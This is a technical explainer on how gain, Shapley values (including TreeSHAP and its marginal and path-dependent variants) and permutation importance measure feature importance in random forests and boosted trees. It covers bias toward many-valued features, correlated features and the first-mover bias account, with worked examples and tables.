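Unbiased split selection chooses a feature and its threshold in separate steps, whereas ordinary trees choose both at once. At each node, the algorithm tests every candidate feature for an association with the outcome, using a test that accounts for the number of categories. It picks the feature with the smallest p-value, then looks for the best threshold. Strobl and colleagues recommend forests of this kind, available as cforest in R, built on samples drawn without replacement. These forests found the strongly informative feature in 99% of runs and the weak one in 37%.

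For boosting, Adler and Painsky choose the feature for each split by cross-validation. They divide the rows in a node into five parts, find each feature's best split on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat this for each part. They then pick the feature with the best average score, or stop splitting if no feature improves on the unsplit node. With this method, the informative feature in their simulation got 99.5% of the gain.

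Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, tested whether unbiased splits lead to more useful rankings. They ranked features with 17 methods on 22 classification datasets, trained other models on the top 5 to 100 features and compared their accuracy. The built-in weights of LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost took the first three places. Their forest with unbiased splits came fourth, just ahead of an ordinary random forest, and cforest with permutation importance came fourteenth. So biased weights can still be good enough for choosing predictive features. They did not test whether the rankings showed which features the models that produced them used.

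### MDI+ and added noise

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, start from the fact that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear regression. Each split becomes a column that records whether a row went left, went right or never reached that node. They prove that a feature's gain, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the share of variance that its own columns explain on the training data. Their replacement, MDI+, changes each part of this calculation:

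1. Turn the splits into columns for all the rows, including the out-of-bag ones, and add the original features as further columns.
2. Fit a regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. Predict each row from one feature's columns, with the other columns set to their averages and with coefficients estimated without that row.
4. Score the feature by how well these predictions match the outcomes.

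In simulations, MDI+ was often more than 10% better than the next best method at finding informative features. However, its scores describe the new regression model rather than the original forest. The third step also leaves a row out of only the regression, so that row may still have influenced the choice of splits.

Li and Melikechi propose a simpler remedy, adding a tiny random number to every categorical value before training. A yes/no feature then has as many possible splits as a continuous one, so the trees can fit noise through either kind. In simulations with 25 continuous and 25 yes/no features, this raised the forest's AUC from 0.80 to 0.94, while cforest and Zhou and Hooker's correction both reached 0.92. It made little difference to XGBoost's rankings. In a bladder cancer dataset with 425 features, cancer stage, which doctors know to be important, rose from a median rank of 36th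 to first. Prediction errors on 51 other datasets hardly changed.

This bias also affects Shapley values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reduces the weight of useless features with many distinct values by penalising features whose importance is unstable, but it does not claim to remove the bias completely.

### Bad measurement or an accurate report of overfitting?

The corrections give useless features a weight near zero. But if the trees split on a useless feature, the model's output still depends on it, as with the tree that memorised customer numbers.

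Splits on noise also noticeably reduce accuracy in less extreme cases. In Strobl and colleagues' strong-signal experiment, ordinary forests misclassified 40% of new cases, while forests with unbiased splits and sampling without replacement misclassified 34%. The best possible rule would misclassify 30%.

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a forest to predict who survived the Titanic and included the passenger number as a feature. The passenger number had a sizeable gain but negligible permutation importance on out-of-bag rows. Both results can be right, because a model can depend on a feature that doesn't help it predict. Shuffling such a feature replaces one arbitrary influence on the prediction with another, so the predictions change but don't become less accurate on average. Permutation importance on new rows therefore misses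 this dependence, while reliance includes it because reliance is calculated without the true outcome.

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a yes/no feature is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome by 0.6, a continuous feature has no effect, and the outcome also includes random noise with variance 1. On a large dataset, each tree splits first on the yes/no feature and then on the continuous one until every leaf contains a single training row. Each tree's prediction for a new case is therefore the outcome of one training row, including that row's noise.

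Redrawing the continuous feature picks a different training row, so the output changes by the difference between two noise values, which has a mean square of 2. Redrawing the yes/no feature flips it half of the time. When it flips, the output changes by 1.2 plus the difference between two noise values, so the reliance is ½ × (1.44 + 2) = 1.72. A forest of such trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample, averages the outcomes of several neighbouring rows, which lowers the variance of the memorised noise from 1 to about 0.46 and reduces both reliances.

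| Measure | Useless continuous feature | Informative yes/no feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Gain corrected with held-out rows | 0 | 0.72 |
| Permutation importance on new rows | 0 | 0.72 |
| Reliance of a single tree | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| Reliance of the forest | 0.92 | 1.18 |

Gain correctly ranks the useless feature above the informative one for each tree, because each tree depends on it more. That ranking is wrong for the forest, because averaging the trees cancels much of the noise in their predictions, while averaging their gains has no such effect. Corrected gain puts the two features in the right order for the forest. Its zero for the useless feature is correct as a measure of how that feature relates to the outcome in the world, but it doesn't reflect the forest's reliance on the feature, which is almost as great as its reliance on the informative one.

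In boosting, a feature's high gain can fairly accurately reflect how much the model has overfitted to it. Adler and Painsky trained models to predict clicks on online adverts from 30,000 rows, half of them clicks. One feature, the device's internet address, had 25,573 different values. In the standard implementation, it got nearly all of the gain and nearly all of the permutation importance on the training rows. On new rows, the model's log-loss, an error measure for predicted probabilities, was 0.915. That is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting a 50% chance of a click for every row, so the model had learned something harmful, probably from the address.

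A practical way to find such features is to compare their permutation importance on training rows and on new rows. In another dataset, of employees' requests for access to company resources, the resource's ID number scored much higher on the training rows than on new ones. When Adler and Painsky removed it and retrained, both the standard implementation and LightGBM made better predictions.

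## How correlated features share or lose weight

A feature can also get a misleading weight because another column carries almost the same information. In a tumour dataset, for example, radius, perimeter and area all describe size. Gain depends on which of these features the trees split on, even though splitting on another would often hardly change the predictions.

### A feature and its copy

Suppose a lender's table has one column for annual income and another for monthly income. Any split on one column can be reproduced on the other, so both always offer the same gain and a tree needs only one of them. According to XGBoost's guide *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*, a forest spreads the weight over both columns, because it trains its trees separately and about half of them use each column. Boosting should put all the weight on one column, because later trees concentrate on what the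 earlier ones missed. The guide adds that reality is not always that simple.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree removes only about a tenth of the error that income can predict, so the next tree can again split on either income or a feature correlated with it. The explanation for boosting would work if the first tree removed all of that error.

Spreading the weight can change a ranking. For model B in the fever and cough example, a forest that considered one random feature at each split gave cough an average gain of 825 and fever 600. If the table has a second, identical cough column, two thirds of the trees start with a cough column and only one third with fever. Fever's average gain rises to 667, and the two cough columns get 379 each. Fever now ranks first, although the forest's prediction for each patient stays the same. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) notes more generally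 that copying a relevant feature affects both its own importance and that of the remaining features.

The new ranking is faithful to the forest. Redrawing one cough column now affects only half of the trees, so the forest's output changes by half as much. Reliance is based on the square of that change, so reliance on the column falls to a quarter of what it was, about 510, while reliance on fever stays at 1,600. But a doctor who read the ranking as a guide to the disease would wrongly conclude that fever is more informative than cough.

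A forest can also give copies too much weight, because duplicating a feature halves its gain but quarters the forest's reliance on it. Suppose the outcome is x + 0.6z, where x and z are independent and each have variance 1, and the table contains x twice. If half of the trees use each copy, each copy of x has a gain of 0.5 and a reliance of 0.5, while z has a gain of 0.36 and a reliance of 0.72. Gain therefore ranks each copy of x above z, even though the forest relies more on z.

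### Same predictions, different weights

Most correlated features are not exact copies. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) studies an outcome that is the sum of two correlated features, a multiple of an independent third feature, and noise. With enough data and deep enough trees, the gains of the two correlated features add up to the variance of their sum. This total is predictable, but two trees that both follow the training algorithm correctly can divide it very differently between the two features.

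In one of Scornet's examples, the outcome depends equally on two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, which both range from 0 to 1. They are always in the same half of that range but are otherwise unrelated, which gives a correlation of 0.75. A tree can start equally well by splitting either feature at 0.5. If it splits on x₁, this reduces the outcome's variance by 0.25, and x₁ gets all the credit. Later splits within each half add 0.021 to each feature's total, so x₁ ends with 0.271 and x₂ with 0.021, a ratio of 13 to 1. If the tree starts with x₂ instead, the ratio is reversed, although both trees fit the data equally well.

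These lopsided weights accurately reflect what each tree uses. If redrawing one feature puts x₁ and x₂ in different halves, the tree that started with x₁ sends the case to the half that x₁ indicates. Its reliance is 0.33 on x₁ and 0.06 on x₂, so it depends mostly on x₁. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that x₁ has a stronger connection to the outcome. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, acknowledge that if a model correctly uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation that credits only that feature is legitimate.

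Scornet recommends averaging gain over many shallow trees. As with fever and cough, this helps only if the trees start with different features. Most of the trees may start with the same feature if the forest considers every feature at every split, because that feature happens to fit the sample slightly better.

The total also depends on the correlation between x₁ and x₂. It is 0.29 in the example but would be 0.17 if they were independent. The third feature gets the first split only if its coefficient is at least twice as large as theirs. Negative correlation lowers the total instead.

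### The first-mover account

Caraker and colleagues propose a mechanism for boosting that they call first-mover bias. Suppose features A and B are correlated and about equally useful:

1. The first tree splits on one of them, say A, because of a tiny difference in the training data.
2. This removes part of A's signal from the errors. B overlaps with A, so B becomes less useful as well.
3. The second tree fits the remaining errors. According to this account, A now has a slight advantage, so the tree is more likely to split on A again.
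4. The advantage compounds over hundreds of rounds, and A ends up with most of the weight.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula for how often the trees split on each feature. Let r be the correlation between A and B, and let T be the number of trees, each with one split. Once the model has used A, the only new information in B is the part that A can't predict, which has variance 1 − r². The derivation compares this with A's full variance of 1, and divides the splits in the same proportion:

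- A gets T/(2 − r²) splits.
- B gets (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²) splits.

With r = 0.9 and T = 100, A gets 84 splits and B gets 16. The ratio of A's splits to B's is 1/(1 − r²), which is 5.26 here and grows without limit as r approaches 1. If every split contributes equally to a feature's weight, the weights have the same ratio.

Caraker and colleagues used the proof language Lean to check the proof of this ratio by computer. They took the split counts as an axiom, so the proof establishes what follows from the formula but not that boosted trees obey it.

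### Predicted and measured ratios

To test the formula, Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 100 trees on 2,000 rows of artificial data, using 30 random seeds. The data had ten features in two groups of five, with every pair of features in a group equally correlated. The table compares the predicted ratio of split counts with the measured ratios.

| Tree depth | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
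|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 (one split) | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The measured ratios rise with the correlation, but far less than predicted. Between r = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the prediction nearly doubles, while the ratio for one-split trees increases by less than a tenth. At depth 3, the correlation hardly affects the ratio. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to the additional splits in each tree, where the other features in the group can be chosen. At depth 10, the ratio is already 2.23 when r is only 0.3, so most of that imbalance must have a cause other than correlation. They suggest that deep trees overfit to the first feature's signal.

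The experiment is an imperfect test of the formula because the derivation assumes a small learning rate, while these models used a rate of 1.0, which adds each tree's full correction to the model. The formula also gives impossible counts for groups of five features. With r = 0.9, one feature would get 84 splits and the other four 16 each, for a total of 148, but 100 one-split trees have at most 100 splits. Only the ratio between the counts, then, can apply to groups larger than pairs.

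Caraker and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that a single split can't capture all of a feature's signal. If the feature has a normal distribution, the best split captures 2/π of its variance, about 64%. They therefore replace r² in the ratio with αr², where α is the share captured. With α = 2/π, the predicted ratio at r = 0.9 falls from 5.26 to 2.06, which is close to the measured 1.99. This version fits one-split trees fairly well, but its ratio no longer grows without limit as r approaches 1 and instead rises only to 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.75.

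### Does the first split favour its own feature?

A more basic problem is that the derivation subtracts A's signal from B but leaves A's signal at full strength, although the first tree has just removed part of it. Fitting A removes more of A's signal than of B's, so the next tree should be more likely to choose B.

In a simplified form of boosting, each round fits a straight line to the one feature that reduces the error most, with a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose the outcome is the average of two features, A and B, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At the start, both features have a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. If the first round uses A, A's covariance with the remaining error falls by 10%, to 0.855. B's falls by only 9%, to 0.8645, so the second round uses B. Each use of a feature reduces its own covariance more than the other's, so the rounds divide almost evenly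 between them.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to *First-Mover Bias* that linear boosting alternates between two equally useful features and produces no net concentration. Their main worked example avoids this problem by letting the outcome depend on A alone. A round on A offers 1/r² times as much gain as a round on B, or 1.23 times as much when r is 0.9, both before and after the first round on A. The example therefore shows a more useful feature staying ahead, but it doesn't show that going first gives a feature an advantage.

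Caraker and colleagues list three ways in which real trees, which are not linear, might break the alternation. Trees split at thresholds, so their gains don't change as smoothly as in a linear model. In deeper trees, the feature at the top influences which features are useful further down. And if each tree can use only some of the features, one feature may get more early splits by chance. These are plausible reasons for some concentration, but they are supposed to amplify an initial advantage, and the linear calculation doesn't produce one.

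If A and B are exact copies, they offer the same gain in every round, regardless of which one the earlier trees used, so only the software's tie-breaking rule can separate them. If the software always takes the column that comes first in the table, that column gets all 100 splits. If it picks at random, each column gets about 50, give or take 5. The original formula predicts 100 and 0, which is right only under the first rule, and then only because of the order of the columns. The ratio therefore does not always grow without limit in boosting.

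The first feature also doesn't displace a clearly better one. Caraker and colleagues generated data in which only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. With a correlation of 0.9 and 5,000 rows, a standard boosted model gave the other feature only 6.8% of the total weight, measured by average Shapley values. The feature that affected the outcome ranked first in all 50 repetitions. Large arbitrary differences in weight arise only when features are both correlated and about equally useful.

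### More trees, more concentration

The most direct evidence for the first-mover account comes from an experiment in which Caraker and colleagues varied the number of trees. They used a group of five features that had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and affected the outcome equally, so an even division would give each feature 20% of the group's weight. They measured the largest share that any of the five received, averaged over 50 repetitions. In a single boosted model, this share rose steadily as they added trees. When they instead divided the same total number of trees among several separately trained models and averaged the models' weights, the largest share in the averaged weights stayed flat.

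The flat result doesn't show that each separate model was balanced. Suppose five models each put 40% of the weight on a different feature and 15% on each of the others. The averaged weights would be exactly 20% each, even though every model is lopsided. (Whether this kind of averaging is a good remedy is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The rising share in the single model is stronger evidence. If each tree picked a feature independently at random, the shares would become more even with more trees, so something must carry over from one round to the next. It could be a first-mover advantage, or a small chance difference in how well the features fit the training sample, which longer training exploits more fully. Forcing the first tree to use a different feature and training the rest of the model on the same data could separate these explanations. If the weight shifted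 to the forced feature, that would support the first-mover account.

Caraker and colleagues compared a model with about 15,000 trees with one chosen in the usual way, by tuning 30 models and keeping the best. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the weights of equally useful features varied slightly more in the large model, with a standard deviation of 26% of their mean, compared with 23% in the tuned model. Without correlation, the figures were 17% and 16%. However, the large model also predicted less accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.73 compared with 0.61, so overfitting may explain some of the difference.

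### Column subsampling

Boosting libraries can restrict each tree to a random subset of the features, much as random forests restrict each split. In XGBoost, the colsample_bytree setting controls this. The restriction spreads weight across the correlated features A and B because some trees can use B but not A.

Suppose features A and B are exact copies, and each tree has access to each column independently with probability q. The imbalance is largest if every tree uses A whenever both are available. A then gets a share q of the trees, and B gets the share that include B but not A, which is q(1 − q). The ratio of A's share to B's is therefore 1/(1 − q). If q is one half, A gets twice as many trees as B, and if q is one tenth, the two are nearly equal. The same limit applies on average to near copies, however strong their correlation, provided that B is the best remaining feature whenever A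 is missing. Only chance can push the ratio for such a pair much above this limit.

Subsampling also makes the result depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues found that without row or column subsampling, XGBoost produced identical rankings in all 50 runs on the same data. An uneven split of weight between correlated features can then look reliable because every run repeats the same arbitrary choice.

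## Shapley values for tree ensembles

Gain depends on the order in which a tree splits on its features. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

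### The formula

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i is revealed after the features in S.

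Take a patient with both symptoms in model B, which predicts 90 for fever and cough together, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. The expected output is 25 if nothing is known, 45 if only the fever is known, 50 if only the cough is known, and 90 if both are. With two features there are two orders:

- If fever comes first, it adds 20 (from 25 to 45) and cough then adds 45.
- If cough comes first, it adds 25 (from 25 to 50) and fever then adds 40.

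The averages are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, which add up to 65, the difference between 90 and 25. Model B's tree splits on cough first, so the Saabas method uses only the second order and ranks fever ahead of cough.

In model A, where the two symptoms play identical roles, Shapley values give each symptom 30 of the 60 points. Lundberg and colleagues showed that tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the points themselves. An equal split was the most common answer.

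### What consistency guarantees

Lundberg and colleagues argue for Shapley values mainly because they are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that revealing a feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whatever else is already known, the value assigned to that feature can't fall. From model A to model B, cough's contribution rises from 20 to 25 if it is revealed first and from 40 to 45 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Shapley values are the only ones that are consistent, add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and assign zero to missing features.

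But consistency concerns how a single feature is scored in two different models, while readers of a ranking compare features within one model. Inconsistent methods such as gain can't be trusted for that comparison, but a consistent method can still mislead. Within one model, the formula guarantees feature i at least as much credit as feature j only if revealing i always gives an output at least as high as revealing j would, whatever else is known. Otherwise, their order depends on how their contributions average out.

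A Shapley value merges a feature's own effect with its interactions, as Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) show in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* with the function f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, and the two can cancel. Let both features be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and take a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Revealing x₁ adds 1 to the expected output if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. But changing x₁ to −1 would move the output from −1 to 1. Over all rows, the mean absolute Shapley value is 1 for both features, although the model's reliance is 10 on x₁ and 8 on x₂.

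### Three ways to treat unknown features

Fever and cough are independent, so there is little doubt about what to expect when only one is known. For correlated features, there are three common definitions of v(S):

- The marginal version, also called interventional, draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones.
- The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from cases that match the known features.
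- The path-dependent version works only for trees. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the first two agree only when the features are independent. A model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ illustrates the difference. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in a given case.

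In the marginal version, knowing x₂ leaves the expected output at 0, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.9. So x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. It gets the average, 0.45, even though the model never uses it, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.55.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. The marginal version is "true to the model" because it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, though it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, while the conditional version is "true to the data" because it reflects how the features vary together. A lender that has to name the factors its system scored needs the marginal version, because the conditional one could list a factor the system didn't use in a refusal letter.

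Their two experiments, on loans and on leukaemia genes, support this division, but the loan result was almost mathematically guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, β_i(x_i − μ_i). The loan experiment measured how much the prediction falls when a feature is reset to its mean. That drop is exactly the feature's marginal value, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk faster.

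In the gene experiment, the conditional version did better partly because the model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Chen and colleagues then trained an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients more evenly over such groups, and computed marginal values for it. These values spread the credit over correlated genes because the model itself used more of them. So a biologist can also change the model instead of switching to conditional values, and keep an explanation that is true to the model.

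If a lender leaves a sensitive feature out of a model, the feature's conditional value can also reveal that other features stand in for it. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a simple correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too.

Liu and colleagues are less willing to use conditional values, even for questions about the world. They agree with an argument from causal inference that marginal values are generally preferable and easier to interpret. But they add that marginal values describe the true relationship only if the features are independent or one makes assumptions about feature combinations that the data don't contain.

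Conditional Shapley values are also hard to compute. Even for linear models, Chen and colleagues had to assume normally distributed features, and their sampling estimates converged more slowly as the correlation between features rose.

### How TreeSHAP works and what it costs

With 100 features, the formula requires v(S) for about 10³⁰ sets. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm computes the path-dependent values without listing all these sets. A tree's expected output is a sum over its leaves, and a feature can affect a leaf's contribution only if the path to that leaf splits on it. A path in a tree of depth 10 has at most ten such features. The weights in the formula depend only on the size of S, so the algorithm tracks what proportion of the sets of each size leads to each branch as it moves down the tree. At the leaves, it turns these proportions into Shapley values and adds these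 up over all the trees.

For M input features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the number of steps grows with T·L·D², compared with T·L·2^M for the direct calculation. Explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, compute the same values differently. They reveal each of the other features with probability p, find the average effect of the feature in question, and average that effect over all p from 0 to 1. For the patient with both symptoms in model B, fever adds 20 if cough is unknown and 40 if it is known. Its average effect at a given p is 20 + 20p, which averages to 30 over all p, as before. In practice, eight fixed values of p are enough to reach the limits of the computer's precision. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, the method was between 1.06 and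 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU.

The marginal version of TreeSHAP needs a background dataset to supply values for the unknown features, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. Liu and colleagues explained 8,000 predictions of a small XGBoost model, using the same 8,000 rows as background. The marginal version took 295 seconds and the path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds. Their algorithm, FastPD, computed the marginal values in 1.26 seconds by processing the background rows once and reusing the results. For shallow trees, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer path-dependent values.

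### Two identical functions with different rankings

Path-dependent values can rank features differently for two trees that give the same output for every input, which is a more serious problem than the assumptions behind the values. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a pair. Both trees output 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, they output 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive.

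Tree 1 splits on x₂ first, then on x₁ where x₂ is positive. Tree 2 splits on x₁ first, then on x₂ in both branches. Both features are negative in 33% of the rows and positive in 39%. Only x₁ is negative in 27%, and only x₂ is negative in the remaining 1%.

The table gives the local values for a row where only x₁ is negative, which makes the output 1. The average output is 1.74. The global weights are averages of the absolute local values over all rows.

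| Measure | x₁, local | x₂, local | x₁, global | x₂, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree 1 | −0.490 | −0.250 | 0.331 | 0.260 |
| Path-dependent, tree 2 | −0.287 | −0.453 | 0.275 | 0.315 |
| Marginal, both trees | −0.395 | −0.345 | 0.342 | 0.323 |
| Reliance, both trees | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.342 | 0.329 |

When features are ranked by absolute Shapley value, x₁ comes first in tree 1 and x₂ comes first in tree 2, both for this row and globally. (Filom and colleagues rank by signed value, which reverses both local orders but leads to the same conclusion.) The two trees compute the same function, and reliance depends only on a model's outputs, so it is the same for both trees. The opposite rankings therefore can't both be faithful, and here the one from tree 2 is wrong.

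The cause is how the path-dependent version treats correlation. In tree 2, x₁ is at the top, so once x₁ is known to be negative, the algorithm uses the share of positive x₂ among rows with negative x₁, as the conditional version would. In tree 1, x₂ is at the top, so the algorithm uses the share of positive x₂ among all rows and ignores what is known about x₁, as the marginal version would. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) describe the general problem in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*. TreeSHAP treats an unknown feature at a split as independent of the known ones, except for what earlier splits on the path have already fixed. The result is a mixture of marginal and conditional values that depends on the tree's layout.

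Consistency doesn't prevent this. Path-dependent values are consistent when v(S) measures a feature's impact, but v(S) itself differs between the two trees.

A slightly different training sample could lead to either tree, because the first split leaves nearly the same variance in both (0.160 in tree 1 and 0.158 in tree 2). The reason an applicant reads could then depend on which tree the lender happened to train, even though both give identical scores. This would affect 27% of applicants.

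Path-dependent values can also credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose two yes/no features agree in 95% of rows, each is 1 in half of them, and the model outputs x₁. A tree could compute this by splitting on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. When both features are 1, x₂ gets 0.225 and x₁ gets 0.275. This is an extreme case, because a greedy search would split on x₁ first and never use x₂.

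It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets and split each model's output into the separate effects of features and their interactions. On 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent approximation of at least one of the largest effects differed from the marginal calculation by more than 30%. A difference of that size doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Using only 100 background rows for the marginal calculation caused errors that large on 9 datasets. In their simulation of two features with a correlation of only 0.3, adding background rows reduced the error of the marginal estimates but not that of the path-dependent values.

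### Which version the libraries use

Path-dependent values are the most widely used, according to Wettenstein and colleagues, and people often get them without choosing them. The documentation of SHAP, a popular Python library for Shapley values, describes a default setting called "auto", which computes marginal values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. This setting first appeared in version 0.47, released in March 2025.

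| Software | Default for tree ensembles |
|---|---|
| SHAP, with background data | Marginal |
| SHAP, without background data | Path-dependent |
| XGBoost's built-in Shapley values | Path-dependent |
| LightGBM's built-in Shapley values | Path-dependent |
| shapiq | Path-dependent |

According to its *Prediction* guide, XGBoost computes exact Shapley values with Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which it adopted in version *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. The new algorithm is faster and numerically more stable, but it computes path-dependent values, so equivalent trees can still get different values. For LightGBM, SHAP's *Census income classification with LightGBM* explains that the built-in method infers its background from the number of training rows in each part of the trees. shapiq, a Python library that also computes interactions, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

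Supplying background data to SHAP is the simplest remedy. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, but Liu and colleagues found that the library used at most 100, however many the user provided. Since May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message when it reduces the background data. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing results from 100 and 200 rows to check whether 100 is enough.

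For CatBoost models, Filom and colleagues derive a formula for marginal Shapley values that needs no background data. CatBoost's trees use the same split at every node on a level, so the row counts stored in the leaves contain the information the formula needs.

### From local values to a global weight

For model B, averaging the absolute local Shapley values over the dataset gives global weights of 20 for fever and 25 for cough. These weights rank cough above fever, which matches how much the model relies on each.

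The average doesn't show how a feature's effects vary from person to person. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of mortality on health data from 9,932 people and found that systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority whose pressure was high. A bar chart of averages can't distinguish such a feature from one with a small effect on everyone. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend plotting each person's Shapley value as a separate dot, coloured by whether the feature is high or low.

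Averaging the sizes of Shapley values can also rank features differently from reliance. Suppose that 2% of a lender's applicants have a bankruptcy, which adds 10 points to the predicted risk, and that half of all applicants rent their homes, which adds 1 point. The two features are independent and don't interact. The Shapley value for bankruptcy is 9.8 for applicants who have one and −0.2 for everyone else, so its average size is 0.39. The average size for renting is 0.5. Renting therefore ranks first, although the model's reliance is 3.92 on bankruptcy and 0.5 on renting.

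This disagreement comes entirely from squaring. Reliance squares each change in the output, so rare but large effects count for more. Averaging the squared Shapley values would also put bankruptcy first. If reliance used absolute changes, it would rank renting first too. Zhou and colleagues call the usual step from local to global values ad hoc because the result is sensitive to how the local values are combined.

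Their alternative applies the Shapley formula directly to the whole dataset, with v(S) defined as the variance of the model's expected output given the features in S. In model B, fever alone explains a variance of 400, cough alone explains 625, and both together explain 1,425. The formula gives 600 to fever and 825 to cough. These equal the average gains in a forest where half the trees start with fever and half with cough, because both calculations average over the two orders of the symptoms. Like reliance, this measure does not use the true outcomes.

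*qshap* (2026) instead divides a boosted model's R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, among the features. Each feature's global weight therefore depends on the true outcomes and measures how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy. A feature that the model has only memorised could score low even if the predictions depend on it heavily.

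## Testing weights by changing the model's inputs

Gain and path-dependent Shapley values both depend on the layout of the trees. Permutation importance doesn't, because it uses only the model's predictions. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, but it works for any model:

1. Measure the model's average error on a set of rows.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the rows, and leave the other features and the outcomes in place.
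3. Measure the same model's error on the altered rows.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

In symbols, the permutation importance of feature j is

P_j = (1/n) Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i′)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

where L is the error measure, y_i is the outcome of row i, and x_i′ is row i with its shuffled value of feature j. Because a single shuffle can be lucky, analysts usually average several.

If L is the squared error, a little algebra connects this score to reliance:

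P_j = R_j + 2 E[(y − f(X))(f(X) − f(X′))]

If the model predicts the correct average outcome for every row, the second term is zero and permutation importance equals reliance, as in the fever and cough example. If the model has memorised noise, the second term is negative on new rows and can cancel the reliance completely, as it did for the useless feature in the earlier single-tree example. An analyst can get reliance from the same shuffled rows by comparing the new predictions with the old ones instead of with the outcomes.

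Random forest software often computes permutation importance separately for each tree, on that tree's out-of-bag rows, and averages the results. This average describes the typical tree, which can differ from the forest. The earlier example forest predicts x + 0.6z from a table containing x twice, and half of its trees use each copy. Shuffling one copy raises the squared error by 2 in half of the trees and by 0 in the rest, an average of 1. Shuffling z raises it by 0.72 in every tree, so the tree-by-tree score ranks each copy of x above z. When the shuffled rows are run through the whole forest, the error rises by 0.5 for each copy of x and by 0.72 for z, which correctly ranks z above each copy.

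### Shuffling creates rows that don't exist

If a table contains both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, use this example to argue against permutation importance for correlated features. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, and the importance score depends partly on how that type of model extrapolates.

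In the first version of *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1 and the ninth had 1.2. The first two had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. In forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 rows, the two correlated features ranked above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth. Linear models gave the correct order, as did the forests and networks when all ten features were independent, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

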